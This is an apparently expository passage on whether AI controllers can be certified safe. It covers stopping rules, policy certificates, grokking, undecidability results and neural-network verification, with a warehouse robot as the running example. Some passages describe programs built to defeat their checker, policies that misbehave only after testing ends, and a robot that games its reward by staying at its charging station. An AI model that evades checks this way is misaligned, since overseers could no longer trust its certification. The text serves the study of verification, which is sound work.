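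No rule can do much better than that, because a learner has to rule out a rival explanation of its data. Suppose A is better, and imagine a rival environment in which both averages sit at the midpoint between the true ones, with B ahead by a hair. A δ-PAC rule recommends A with probability at least 1 − δ in the real environment and at most δ in the rival, so its data must tell the two apart. In the rival, each average has moved by half the gap. For scores with variance 1, one trip then supplies on average (gap/2)²/2 = gap²/8 units of evidence against the rival, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data distinguish two distributions. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the rule needs at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) units in total. Dividing gives

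expected number of trips ≥ (8/gap²) × ln(1/(2.4δ)).

For δ = 0.01 the logarithm is about 3.73, so a gap of 0.1 requires about 3,000 trips and a gap of 0.01 about 300,000. Reducing δ increases the bound far less. With a gap of 0.1, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it only to about 6,700 trips. Robbins' rule uses about three and a half times the minimum in the example above, but its expected number of trips approaches the bound as δ approaches zero.

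### Dividing the trials

With more than two options, a learner can save many trials by dividing them well among the options. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) worked out the ideal division in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*. For three options that succeed 50%, 10% and 2% of the time, the best option gets about 39% of the trials, the second-best about 42% and the worst about 19%.

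The ideal division of trials depends on the options' success rates, which the learner is still estimating. Garivier and Kaufmann's strategy, Track-and-Stop, computes the division from its current estimates and tries whichever option is furthest behind its share. It also tries every option occasionally, because a few unlucky results could otherwise make the learner abandon a good option and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Track-and-Stop ends when the hypothesis that the leading option is best fits the data sufficiently better than any alternative in which a rival is at least as good.

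The probability that this test certifies a wrong answer stays below δ however the learner divides its trials among the options. But if the learner neglects an option, the test may never stop.

A developer might prefer to fix the number of trials in advance. The learner then has to recommend an option when the trials run out, however unclear the results are. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that a learner with a fixed number of trials is at a disadvantage if it doesn't know how hard the problem is, and that a learner free to choose when to stop can adapt to the difficulty without this disadvantage.

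### When the gap is unknown

Since the learner doesn't know the gap, it cannot tell a small gap from a tie. If the routes are equally good, a δ-PAC rule can recommend A with probability at most δ, because an environment where B is slightly better would produce almost the same data. The same holds for B. The rule therefore stops with probability at most 2δ, and otherwise it collects data forever.

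The usual remedy is to accept any option within ε of the best. The learner can then stop once it has either found the best option or established that the difference between the top options is too small to matter. It needs at most on the order of 1/ε² trials, however small that difference is. The developer chooses ε and can therefore calculate this limit in advance.

Several policies may be correct, which complicates the stopping test. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) handles this by searching for counterexamples. The learner draws environments that are plausible given its data and looks for one in which a candidate policy falls more than ε short of optimal. It stops when a set number of draws has produced no counterexample for some candidate.

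A tolerance on average reward can also hide rare disasters. If ε is two points per trip, the learner may certify the shortcut that causes a collision every 10,000 trips, since that route loses only one point per trip on average. One response is to use an objective that gives very poor outcomes more weight than an average does. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) gives a stopping rule for such an objective, but someone still has to decide how much more weight a collision should carry.

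### From single choices to whole policies

A policy chooses an action in every state, so even a small warehouse task with 1,000 states and four actions has 4<sup>1000</sup> deterministic policies. If the developer has narrowed these down to a short list, bandit methods apply almost unchanged. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) keeps a confidence band for the value of each policy on a fixed finite list and stops once one band lies entirely above all the others. The difficulty depends mainly on how close the second-best policy's value is to the best, and less on the length of the list. The best policy on the list may still behave incorrectly, since every controller the developer trained might drive into people who crouch.

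*Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere, 2021) compares all policies at once by estimating the environment itself. Every policy shares the same states and actions, so one observation gives information about many policies. But the robot cannot jump straight to the state it needs to test next, and it collects data it may not need while driving there. The paper adds this restriction to the lower bound and gives an algorithm whose expected number of steps is, for small δ, within a factor of two of a more easily computed version of the bound.

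They also give a loose estimate of how the required number of steps grows, which is in proportion to

1 / (μ<sub>min</sub> × Δ² × (1 − γ)³).

Here μ<sub>min</sub> is again the frequency of the rarest state-action pair, Δ is the smallest loss from a single wrong action, and γ is the discount factor. With μ<sub>min</sub> = 0.0001, Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this comes to a billion steps, not counting constants and the factor for δ.

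Al Marjani and colleagues assume that there is a unique best policy and that the learner can get from any state to any other. If the robot can fall off the loading dock and can't get back up, it may never see the states it needs to compare policies, in which case no stopping rule can identify the best policy for the whole warehouse.

In *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026), the learner also works without resets and judges policies by long-run reward per step. It can stop when a lower bound on the reward of the policy it would output is close enough to an upper bound on the reward of the best policy. It makes repeated attempts in stages. The allowed probability of error for each attempt shrinks with the fourth power of the stage number, while the number of attempts in a stage grows only with its square, so these probabilities have a finite sum,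 which the algorithm keeps within δ.

### Why low regret is not a certificate

Much of reinforcement learning theory measures a learner by its regret, which is the total reward it has lost compared with an optimal policy. Suppose a robot's regret after a million episodes is at most 1,000 points. Its average loss is at most a thousandth of a point per episode, but it may have had 999,000 perfect episodes and 1,000 in which it lost a full point. We can't tell from the regret bound which episodes were bad, so the next one may be bad too.

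Minimising regret can even slow identification of the best option. A learner that minimises lost reward seldom tries options that look inferior, so it gathers little evidence about whether they are. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a result that, with a fixed budget, any sampling strategy designed to minimise regret does poorly at finding the best option.

Uniform-PAC bounds are stronger than PAC or regret bounds. They limit the number of episodes in which the policy falls more than ε short of optimal, for every ε at once. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes them as a bridge between the PAC and regret traditions because each uniform-PAC bound implies a regret bound. But a learner with at most 500 bad episodes left could have them at any time, so a limit on their number is not enough to certify the current policy for release.

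Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, designed algorithms that compute a certificate before each episode, which is a limit on how far the current policy falls short of optimal. From the same data, the algorithm calculates a score that the best possible policy cannot exceed on average, by adding a margin for uncertainty to every estimate, and a score that the current policy will at least reach on average, by subtracting a margin. If the two scores are 52 and 47, the current policy is at most five points short of optimal. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certificates in a run are correct together, so an owner can watch them and stop training when one is low enough.

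An algorithm could satisfy this condition by always reporting the largest possible shortfall. To rule that out, Dann and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of episodes whose certificate exceeds ε. With *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, the bound is of order *SAH*²/ε² + *S*²*AH*³/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

They also tested a version that receives a description of the situation, called the context, before each episode. In a simulation with 10 states and 40 actions, they changed the mix of contexts after two million episodes. The policy's true shortfall jumped, and the certificates rose with it. The correlation between the two over the run was 0.94. This is encouraging for changes that show up in the context. But if something changed that the context didn't record, such as the floor becoming slippery, the algorithm would keep combining old and new data, and its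 certificates could be wrong without any visible sign.

### Beyond tables

All these bounds become impractical as the number of states grows. In the worst case, any method needs on the order of *SAH*²/ε² episodes. With 1,000 states (*S*), four actions (*A*), 100 steps per episode (*H*) and a tolerance (ε) of one point out of a possible 100, that is 40 million episodes. A robot that uses cameras has far more possible states than it could ever visit, so it has to generalise from the ones it has seen.

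Stopping rules exist for one simple form of generalisation, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of *d* known features (Taupin, Jedra and Proutière, 2022, *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs*). The paper's bound on the number of samples does not include the number of states. It grows with (*d*/(ε + Δ)²) × (ln(1/δ) + *d*), where Δ is the smallest gap in reward for a suboptimal action. The main result requires a learner that can request a sample from any state, as in a simulator.

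Deep networks learn their own features, and nobody can normally show that the environment is linear in them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* warns that using the linear bounds with such features can produce misleading confidence. It suggests checking whether prediction errors on held-out data grow with episode length, which would indicate a bad fit. Passing this check would not prove that the linear assumption holds. The survey lists guarantees for over-parameterised models, under conditions verifiable from data, as an open problem. It also calls stopping rules that adapt to the gap "almost entirely unexplored" for models that generalise, but this overlooks the work of Taupin and colleagues.

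In another approach, the system learns when to stop. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) treats stopping as an action, with a penalty for each further sample and a penalty for stopping that grows as the current best answer becomes less likely to be correct. The optimal policy stops when another sample is no longer worth the penalty. The likelihood that an answer is correct comes from a prior, a probability distribution over the environments that the learner might face, so the result weakens if the prior gives the real environment almost no probability. The proof also doesn't cover a trained network that only approximates the optimal policy.

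### What a flat loss curve shows

Developers of large networks usually do not use any of these rules. They often stop training when the loss, a measure of the network's error, has been flat for a while. A flat loss shows only that the measured error has stopped changing, whereas a stopping test shows that the data would be improbable if a rival answer were correct. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network's performance on unseen data can improve sharply long after its training loss has levelled off.

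Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), they trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks soon reached about 100% accuracy on the training examples but stayed at chance on held-out ones. After orders of magnitude more training steps, held-out accuracy also rose to about 100%.

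The network can keep changing throughout the flat stretch. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), its internal representations may still shift after the training loss makes the task look nearly solved. The paper also notes that metrics with a pass mark can make gradual progress look sudden, so the change may be less abrupt than the accuracy curve suggests.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the delay occurs in ridge regression, a standard linear method, so it doesn't require a deep network. A model with two weights illustrates how. The model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the correct answer is *x*₁, and *x*₂ happens to be 0 in every training example. Training starts with *w*₂ = 10. The first weight soon comes close to 1, and the training error falls almost to zero. The second weight doesn't affect that error, so it changes only through weight decay,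 which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If decay removes 0.01% per step, *w*₂ takes about 69,000 steps to fall from 10 to 0.01. Meanwhile, the training error stays flat while predictions for new inputs go from very bad to very good.

Now suppose the correct answer is *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. Every training example is the same as before, so the run is identical, but *w*₂ passes 3 on its way to zero and the model ends up wrong. The flat curve is therefore the same whether the run will eventually succeed or fail. In any linear model with more weights than training examples, the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined.

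Xu and colleagues show that training settings can lengthen or remove the delay in grokking, and they conclude that grokking is not an inherent failure of deep learning. A developer who knows the relevant quantities could therefore sometimes predict the delay. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that researchers have done this in solvable models, using the sample size, the strength of regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) and the geometry of the problem. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that a model may learn the useful feature almost perfectly but still reach a required test accuracy late or never, because some of its fitting to irrelevant details remains.

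The delay also varies with model size and with chance. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay as the number of passes through the data between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 98% held-out accuracy. It trains each size of model from ten random starts and looks for the smallest size at which all ten runs show a delay.

These are small networks and linear models that learn from labelled examples, so they don't establish how often large reinforcement-learning systems behave this way. They do show that a plateau doesn't always mean learning has ended. Held-out data offer some protection, since a developer who tests the arithmetic network on them during its plateau will see that it is failing. However, the held-out curve is also flat before it rises.

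### Assumptions that δ does not cover

A formal stopping rule avoids the weakness of a flat learning curve only if the rule's assumptions hold. Its error probability δ includes the risk of unlucky samples from the assumed environment, but not the risk that the actual environment is different.

The rules assume that the environment is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change. If the warehouse adds a night shift halfway through training, the robot's averages combine data from two environments and may be accurate for neither. The rules for bandits and tables also need a known limit on how widely rewards can vary. Without one, a sufficiently rare collision with a sufficiently large penalty could reverse the result of any comparison.

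Stopping rules also require sufficient exploration. To learn what happens when it fails to brake for a person, a robot has to fail to brake many times, in many states. Al Marjani and colleagues observe that deliberately getting into difficulty can speed up learning, but they have in mind games and prototypes in a factory, where losses during training matter little. For a robot that works near people, the developer would have to run the exploration in a simulator, and the certificate would then cover only the robot's behaviour in that simulator.

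Finally, the reward has to measure what the owner wants. For the robot that scores best by staying at its charging station, more data will only strengthen the evidence for that policy, and a stopping rule with δ = 0.01 can certify with 99% confidence that staying there earns the most reward.

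## What no checking procedure can decide

A stopping rule works from samples, and an unlucky sample can mislead it. Even if the developer freezes the robot's policy and gives an outside examiner the complete code, every parameter and as much computing time as the examiner wants, the examiner cannot rely on a general checker. Such a checker would read any program's code and always report correctly whether it meets the specification, and none can exist for programs in general. The reason goes back to a problem that Alan Turing settled in 1936.

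### The halting problem

Some programs halt, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that searches for an odd number divisible by two. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would halt on that input.

Suppose such a procedure, *D*, exists. We can then write a program *G* that takes a program's text as input and uses *D* to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If *D* reports that it halts, *G* loops forever. Otherwise, *G* halts. When *G* is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what *D* reports about it. *D* is therefore wrong about *G*, so no such procedure exists.

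A question is undecidable if no procedure always finishes with the correct answer. Whether a program halts is undecidable. Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does, but no procedure can confirm that a program never halts in every case where this is true. If one could, we could decide whether any program halts by running the procedure alongside it until either the program halted or the procedure confirmed that it never would.

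Undecidability means only that no single method gives the right answer for every program in a collection. For any one program, the answer is "yes" or "no", so a program that prints the right answer exists, even if nobody knows which answer that is. Many individual programs are also easy to judge.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) extended the result to harmful behaviour. Pérez-Acle restates their construction as a program that works on a puzzle and does something forbidden if it finds a solution. For example, a rule might forbid the robot from ever entering aisle nine. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a controller that keeps the robot still while simulating *M* on *w*, then drives it into aisle nine if the simulation finishes. This controller breaks the rule exactly when *M* halts on *w*, so a checker that judged every controller correctly would solve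 the halting problem.

The same limit applies to other rules. In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, and pick a program *q* that has it. For any program *M* and input *w*, write a new program that first simulates *M* on *w* and, if that finishes, behaves like *q*. The new program has the property exactly when *M* halts on *w*. If the program that runs forever without output has the property instead, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it.

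Rice's theorem covers what a program does, not its text. A checker can easily decide whether a controller's code contains an instruction to enter aisle nine. A controller without one is safe, but a controller with one may also be safe, because it may never reach that instruction.

### A program whose safety is an open problem

Pérez-Acle also gives an example that looks less contrived than the controller above, a program only a few lines long. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes (for example, 10 = 3 + 7). The program tries to write 4, 6, 8 and so on as such sums, and takes the forbidden action if it reaches a number for which this is impossible, so it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true.

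Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any test anyone is likely to run. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and saw no violation. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, broke the rule at step 1,001. The test could therefore catch violations, but only those that occurred before it ended.

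A proof of the Goldbach conjecture might appear next year and would be a valid certificate, so the Goldbach program is not undecidable. But it does show that full access can be of little help, because an examiner who has the whole program, understands every line and knows exactly what the rule forbids still cannot tell whether the program will break it.

### What a finite record can settle

Whether some procedure can confirm every violation of a requirement is a separate question from whether some procedure can confirm every case of compliance. Confirming here means verification with certainty in Kelly's sense, so a procedure that confirms violations may run forever on compliant programs, and vice versa. Pérez-Acle answers both questions for three requirements in an unreviewed preprint whose main proofs are short applications of classical results.

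| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

The first row follows from the aisle-nine controller. Running it reveals any violation, but confirming that it is safe would require confirming that *M* never halts.

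The second row needs two more controllers. On each delivery request *n*, counting from 0, the first controller simulates *M* for *n* steps. If *M* has halted by then, the robot never delivers that parcel, and otherwise it does. If *M* halts at step 500, every request from number 500 on fails. If *M* never halts, every parcel arrives, so a procedure that could confirm every case of compliance could also confirm that *M* never halts whenever that is true, which no procedure can do. The second controller simulates *M* on each request and delivers only once the simulation finishes. It fails to deliver exactly when *M* never halts, so no procedure can confirm every violation either.

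The ranking certificate for the corridor is consistent with this theorem because it proves eventual delivery for one controller in a known corridor. The theorem shows only that no system of certificates covers every controller that delivers.

Pérez-Acle also characterises all the requirements on visible behaviour that evidence can confirm. For each one, a program can generate a list of finite records such that a system complies exactly when its behaviour begins with one of them. "Sound the horn as the first action" qualifies, because nothing the robot does later can undo it. "Never enter aisle nine" does not, because a robot that has stayed out so far may still enter later. Pérez-Acle advises writing requirements in the first form where possible, for instance by requiring a program to publish a signed statement before it acts. This makes compliance confirmable by changing the requirement,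 and the new requirement may not ensure safety, since a robot that always sounds its horn first can still run someone over.

### Programs that consult their checker

For any sound checker, there is a safe program that it fails to certify, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches all possible certificates for one that the checker would accept as evidence that the program itself is safe. By a standard result, programs can refer to their own text in this way. If the program finds such a certificate, it sends the robot into aisle nine. A sound checker cannot accept any such certificate, because accepting it would make the program unsafe. The search therefore never ends, the robot never moves, and the program is safe but uncertified.

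The missed program need not be much longer than the checker. For four checkers of 64 to 409 characters, Pérez-Acle built such programs by adding 938 to 949 characters to each. An examiner who follows the argument can see that the program is safe and add it to an approved list. But extending the list creates a new checker, and the same method produces a program that the new checker misses.

The question becomes decidable if the rule covers only the first *T* steps, because the examiner can run the program for *T* steps and check whether it breaks the rule. Reading the code is quicker for many programs, but no method can be both always correct and always quicker. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes well before step *T*, the program has time to make the verdict wrong. An always-correct checker therefore needs about *T*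 steps on some programs, up to a constant factor on a machine that simulates programs efficiently.

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, at limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The one that ran it for half the limit was wrong every time, because the program waited for the verdict and then acted. The other six, which included a coin flip and a search of the code for the forbidden instruction, were also wrong at every limit.

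A simulator can replay a single run, since a controller that makes 100 decisions a second makes only 3.6 million in a ten-hour shift. But the robot's run depends on its sensor readings. Even if there were only two possible readings at each decision, 40 decisions would allow 2⁴⁰ different runs, about a trillion.

### What a gatekeeper can still admit

A gatekeeper may not need a verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that a gatekeeper must admit from the larger group that it may admit. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable set that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones; other safe programs are optional. When the programs it must admit all have a simple form, such as loading a number and returning it, the gatekeeper can recognise them from their text without error.

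Some operating systems already work this way when they load small kernel extensions called eBPF programs. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have done no harm.

Admitting only a simple set of systems can exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this on models with few enough states to classify exactly. The set of models that contain no forbidden action anywhere included 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

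A developer can do better than these figures suggest, because they choose what to submit and can rewrite a program that the checker cannot analyse. This is harder with a learned policy, because ordinary training optimises the policy's score without regard to whether a checker can analyse the result. The developer therefore has to impose a checkable form on the policy before or during training.

### Random programs and hostile ones

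To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. The highest miss rate at any length was 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

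Pérez-Acle concludes that the programs that defeat a checker are mostly ones somebody designed to defeat it, while a random program that breaks the rule usually does so within the first few steps. However, no test length is enough for every program, and in the experiment longer programs needed longer tests.

More steps did not eliminate one kind of error. Between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on length, still failed the confidentiality test at every limit from 64 steps up. Pérez-Acle examined these failures at two of the longer limits and found that every program published the same endless sequence under both secrets, but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

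These rates describe random strings of instructions, and Pérez-Acle does not offer them as estimates for deployed AI agents. They also exclude programs whose eventual behaviour the experiment could not establish, some of which may break the rule very late. A trained policy is neither random nor designed by an adversary. But a developer who keeps training until a policy passes a particular test is selecting for passing, and a policy that misbehaves only after the test ends also passes.

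### Agarwal's trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) applies results of this kind to alignment, the requirement that an AI system act as people intend. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters. Any two of the three are possible. For example, a verifier that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable, and one that always answers "unaligned" is sound and tractable.

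The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and its argument changed between its March and May 2026 versions. In the March version, one lemma required alignment to depend only on a system's input-output behaviour. Another required two systems that give the same output on every input but differ in alignment. These requirements contradict each other, because under the first, two systems with the same behaviour must be either both aligned or both misaligned.

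Distribution shift cannot support the second lemma by revealing a hidden difference after release, because it changes which inputs arrive and how often, not how a system responds to each one. Two robots that respond identically to every possible input, including every possible history if they have memory, will respond identically in any warehouse. A shift can make two systems behave differently only if they respond differently to at least one input that testing missed. Most of the evidence cited in the March version concerns this weaker case, in which systems agree on their training data and differ elsewhere. Such systems exist and are a serious problem for testing, but they do not establish the lemma.

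Someone could instead define alignment by a system's internal goals, so that two robots that behave identically might differ in alignment. The second lemma would then hold but the first would fail, and Rice's theorem would no longer apply, because it concerns only behaviour.

The May version removes the contradiction by assuming only that, for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system agree on the whole set. Two theorems replace the lemmas. The first is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. The second is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may agree on all of them.

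Agarwal's own example shows a gap in the second theorem. A system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The proof assumes the verifier can only try inputs and observe outputs. But under the paper's definition, the verifier is given the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ can decide whether the system is aligned by comparing θ with 0.05.

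A verifier that cannot read θ can still identify almost every aligned system with one query. At input 0.05 the system outputs 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so a verifier that certifies on an output of 1 is sound and rejects only the aligned system with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal derives a much larger unavoidable gap, at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) after *n* queries, by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its inputs. However, an examiner normally knows the specification before choosing inputs.

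Agarwal also argues that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP, the unproven hypothesis that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. But the first theorem relies on a verification problem for neural networks that is NP-complete. If P = NP, that problem would have a fast, sound and complete verifier, even though the verifier must cover infinitely many inputs. The theorem's conclusion therefore applies to an examiner who can only query the system, not to one who has its code.

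The first theorem is better supported for systems that can carry out any computation, where it is Rice's theorem and applies to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. It is too broad for ordinary feedforward networks, because it covers any non-trivial alignment property, and some non-trivial properties of these networks are easy to verify. For example, an examiner can decide whether a network outputs 1 when every input is zero by running it once. Other properties are very hard to verify.

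### When the system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita, in another unreviewed preprint, also considers a system that modifies its own code, unlike the unchanging systems discussed so far. A fixed rule turns each version's code into the next version's code, and the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour. If the rule makes some safe versions unsafe but leaves at least one behaviour's status as safe or unsafe unchanged, no algorithm can decide for every version whether the next modification will change its status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

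The theorem as stated assumes that a program that never produces output is unsafe. This excludes simple prohibitions, which such a program satisfies. The assumption is unnecessary because Rice's theorem requires only that some behaviours are safe and others are not.

Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion from this, that even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be, unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing. That does not follow. A program can keep its status by being unsafe both before and after the modification, so part of the difficulty in the theorem is judging whether the current version is safe. In an example from the same paper, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification deletes every answer except the one to input 0. If the current version is safe, the next one isn't, and an algorithm can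 report this without examining any code.

The conclusion is correct for other modification rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers request 0, and each modification renumbers the requests so that the next version handles request 0 the way the current version handles request 1. A certificate for request 0 contains no information about request 1, and whether the program answers request 1 may depend on any halting question.

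Which modifications are permitted therefore matters more than whether the system keeps changing. If every modification must leave the robot's emergency stop intact, and the stop alone satisfies the specification, the robot can keep changing its routes and remain certified. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the modifications can avoid the theorem, with some loss of self-improvement, but still concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates.

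The paper extends the argument to supervision. An AI system that could audit a general AI system would itself be general, so it would need its own auditor, and the chain would never end. This assumes that the auditor has to work out everything the audited system might do. A checker that only verifies a proof supplied by the audited system can be far simpler than that system.

### The general claim that alignment cannot be verified

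In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Agarwal and Alfonseca et al. to argue more broadly that reliably certifying alignment across open-ended conditions of use is generally infeasible. Großmann concedes that the theorems are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. The argument therefore counts against a universal certifier but leaves open whether a particular robot can be certified.

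In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes much further and describes safe AI through machine learning as a logical contradiction. Yao claims that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. If so, an input on which a policy does harm is a short proof that the policy is unsafe, but no known kind of short proof can establish safety for every safe policy. This is a finite counterpart of the asymmetry between violations and compliance. The result concerns the worst case, so many policies could still be easy to verify.

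Yao's central argument, which doesn't depend on complexity theory, is that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules that good behaviour requires, yet making a learned system safe requires examples that only such a list could supply. However, checking a behaviour doesn't always require the rules for producing it. Nobody can write down rules for steering by camera in every situation, but the single rule "never enter aisle nine" applies in all of them. The argument is stronger for requirements such as "do not mislead the user", though the obstacle there is the lack of a specification.

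Both papers are unreviewed preprints. Yao described a machine-checked version of the main theorems as still in progress in June 2025.

### One finite network

The strongest theorems above concern all programs, with no limit on time, memory or input length, whereas a robot has such limits. Melo and colleagues argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) that these limits remove the undecidability. According to Gumbau Mezquita, their argument is that a system can in principle be checked exhaustively if it is certain to halt and has only finitely many possible inputs. Pérez-Acle describes their setting as one with fixed-length inputs and agrees that exact evaluation is possible there.

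Safety is undecidable in general even for controllers that halt on every request. Suppose that, on request *n*, a controller simulates a program *M* for *n* steps, then enters the forbidden aisle nine if *M* has halted and delivers the parcel otherwise. This controller always halts, but it is safe on every request exactly when *M* never halts. If inputs have a fixed length, the examiner can decide whether such a controller is safe by running it on every possible input.

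Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no procedure can certify a property for all possible finite machines, even though checking it for one machine is decidable. This is correct, but the warehouse owner only needs to certify the one machine being bought. The reply would matter if the robot could later turn itself into any other finite machine, but freezing it rules that out.

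A trained network performs a fixed number of operations to process one input, so the halting problem doesn't arise for a single pass. A policy that runs for months and keeps a memory is also a finite machine. If it runs deterministically and its program and memory together have *m* bits, it has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. After 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps it must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it repeats itself, so it will never break a rule it hasn't already broken. If the policy also receives sensor input, the examiner would have to account for the possible inputs as well. Agarwal notes that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, cannot carry out arbitrary computation in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires.

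An agent that writes programs for other computers to run comes closer to the general, undecidable case, because it may write any kind of program. If each program has a time limit, its behaviour becomes decidable again, but checking it requires running the program.

A problem can be decidable and still take too long to solve in practice. A program with 300 bits of state has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a single small camera image has far more than 300 bits. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about all programs with *m* bits of state must take on the order of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps on some of them, and must use nearly *m* bits of memory or more. These bounds apply to a checker that has to be right about every program of that size, so someone examining one particular network can still look for regularities in it that settle many inputs at once.

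## Mathematical proofs about trained networks and controllers

A trained network is a fixed formula, so a few lines of algebra can bound its output for every input between 0 and 1. Testing can't do this because there are too many inputs to run. Programs called neural-network verifiers automate the algebra. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs, and a property that the output should have throughout the region. It searches for either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output lacks the property. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a verifier that always finds one or the other, because a single pass through a network always finishes.

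### Bounding the output

Each unit in a typical network multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a very small network sets the warehouse robot's braking force *y* from a number *x* that measures how close the nearest person is, from 0 (far away) to 1 (almost touching):

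*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5).

A negative *y* would speed the robot up, so the owner wants a proof that *y* ≥ 0 for every *x* from 0 to 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit in turn. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. Since *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(*x* − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. These ranges give a lower bound on *y* of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

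This bound is true but too weak, because it combines the lowest value of ReLU(*x*), at *x* = 0, with the highest value of ReLU(*x* − 0.5), at *x* = 1, and no single *x* gives both.

Splitting the region at 0.5 solves the problem, because two cases then cover all of its infinitely many inputs. If *x* is at most 0.5, then ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is 0 and *y* = ReLU(*x*), which is never negative. If *x* is at least 0.5, then ReLU(*x*) is at least 0.5 and ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is at most 0.5, so *y* is at least 0.

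A better verifier can prove the property without splitting, by bounding ReLU with a straight line instead of a range. For *z* between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(*z*) is at most *z*/2 + 1/4. Substituting *z* = *x* − 0.5 gives ReLU(*x* − 0.5) ≤ *x*/2, so *y* ≥ *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2, which is never negative. This works because the line preserves information that ranges lose about how both terms depend on *x*. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of such lines to tighten its bounds, and splits the problem only where the bounds are still too loose.

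Bound propagation is sound because the true outputs always lie within the bounds, so a verifier that uses it can't prove a false property. Loose bounds can still make the verifier miss a proof. For ReLU networks, splitting also makes the method complete, given enough time.

### Why verification can take so long

A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which of these each ReLU does, the network is linear and standard methods can quickly check whether a property holds. But *n* ReLUs can produce up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all of them would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast solution.

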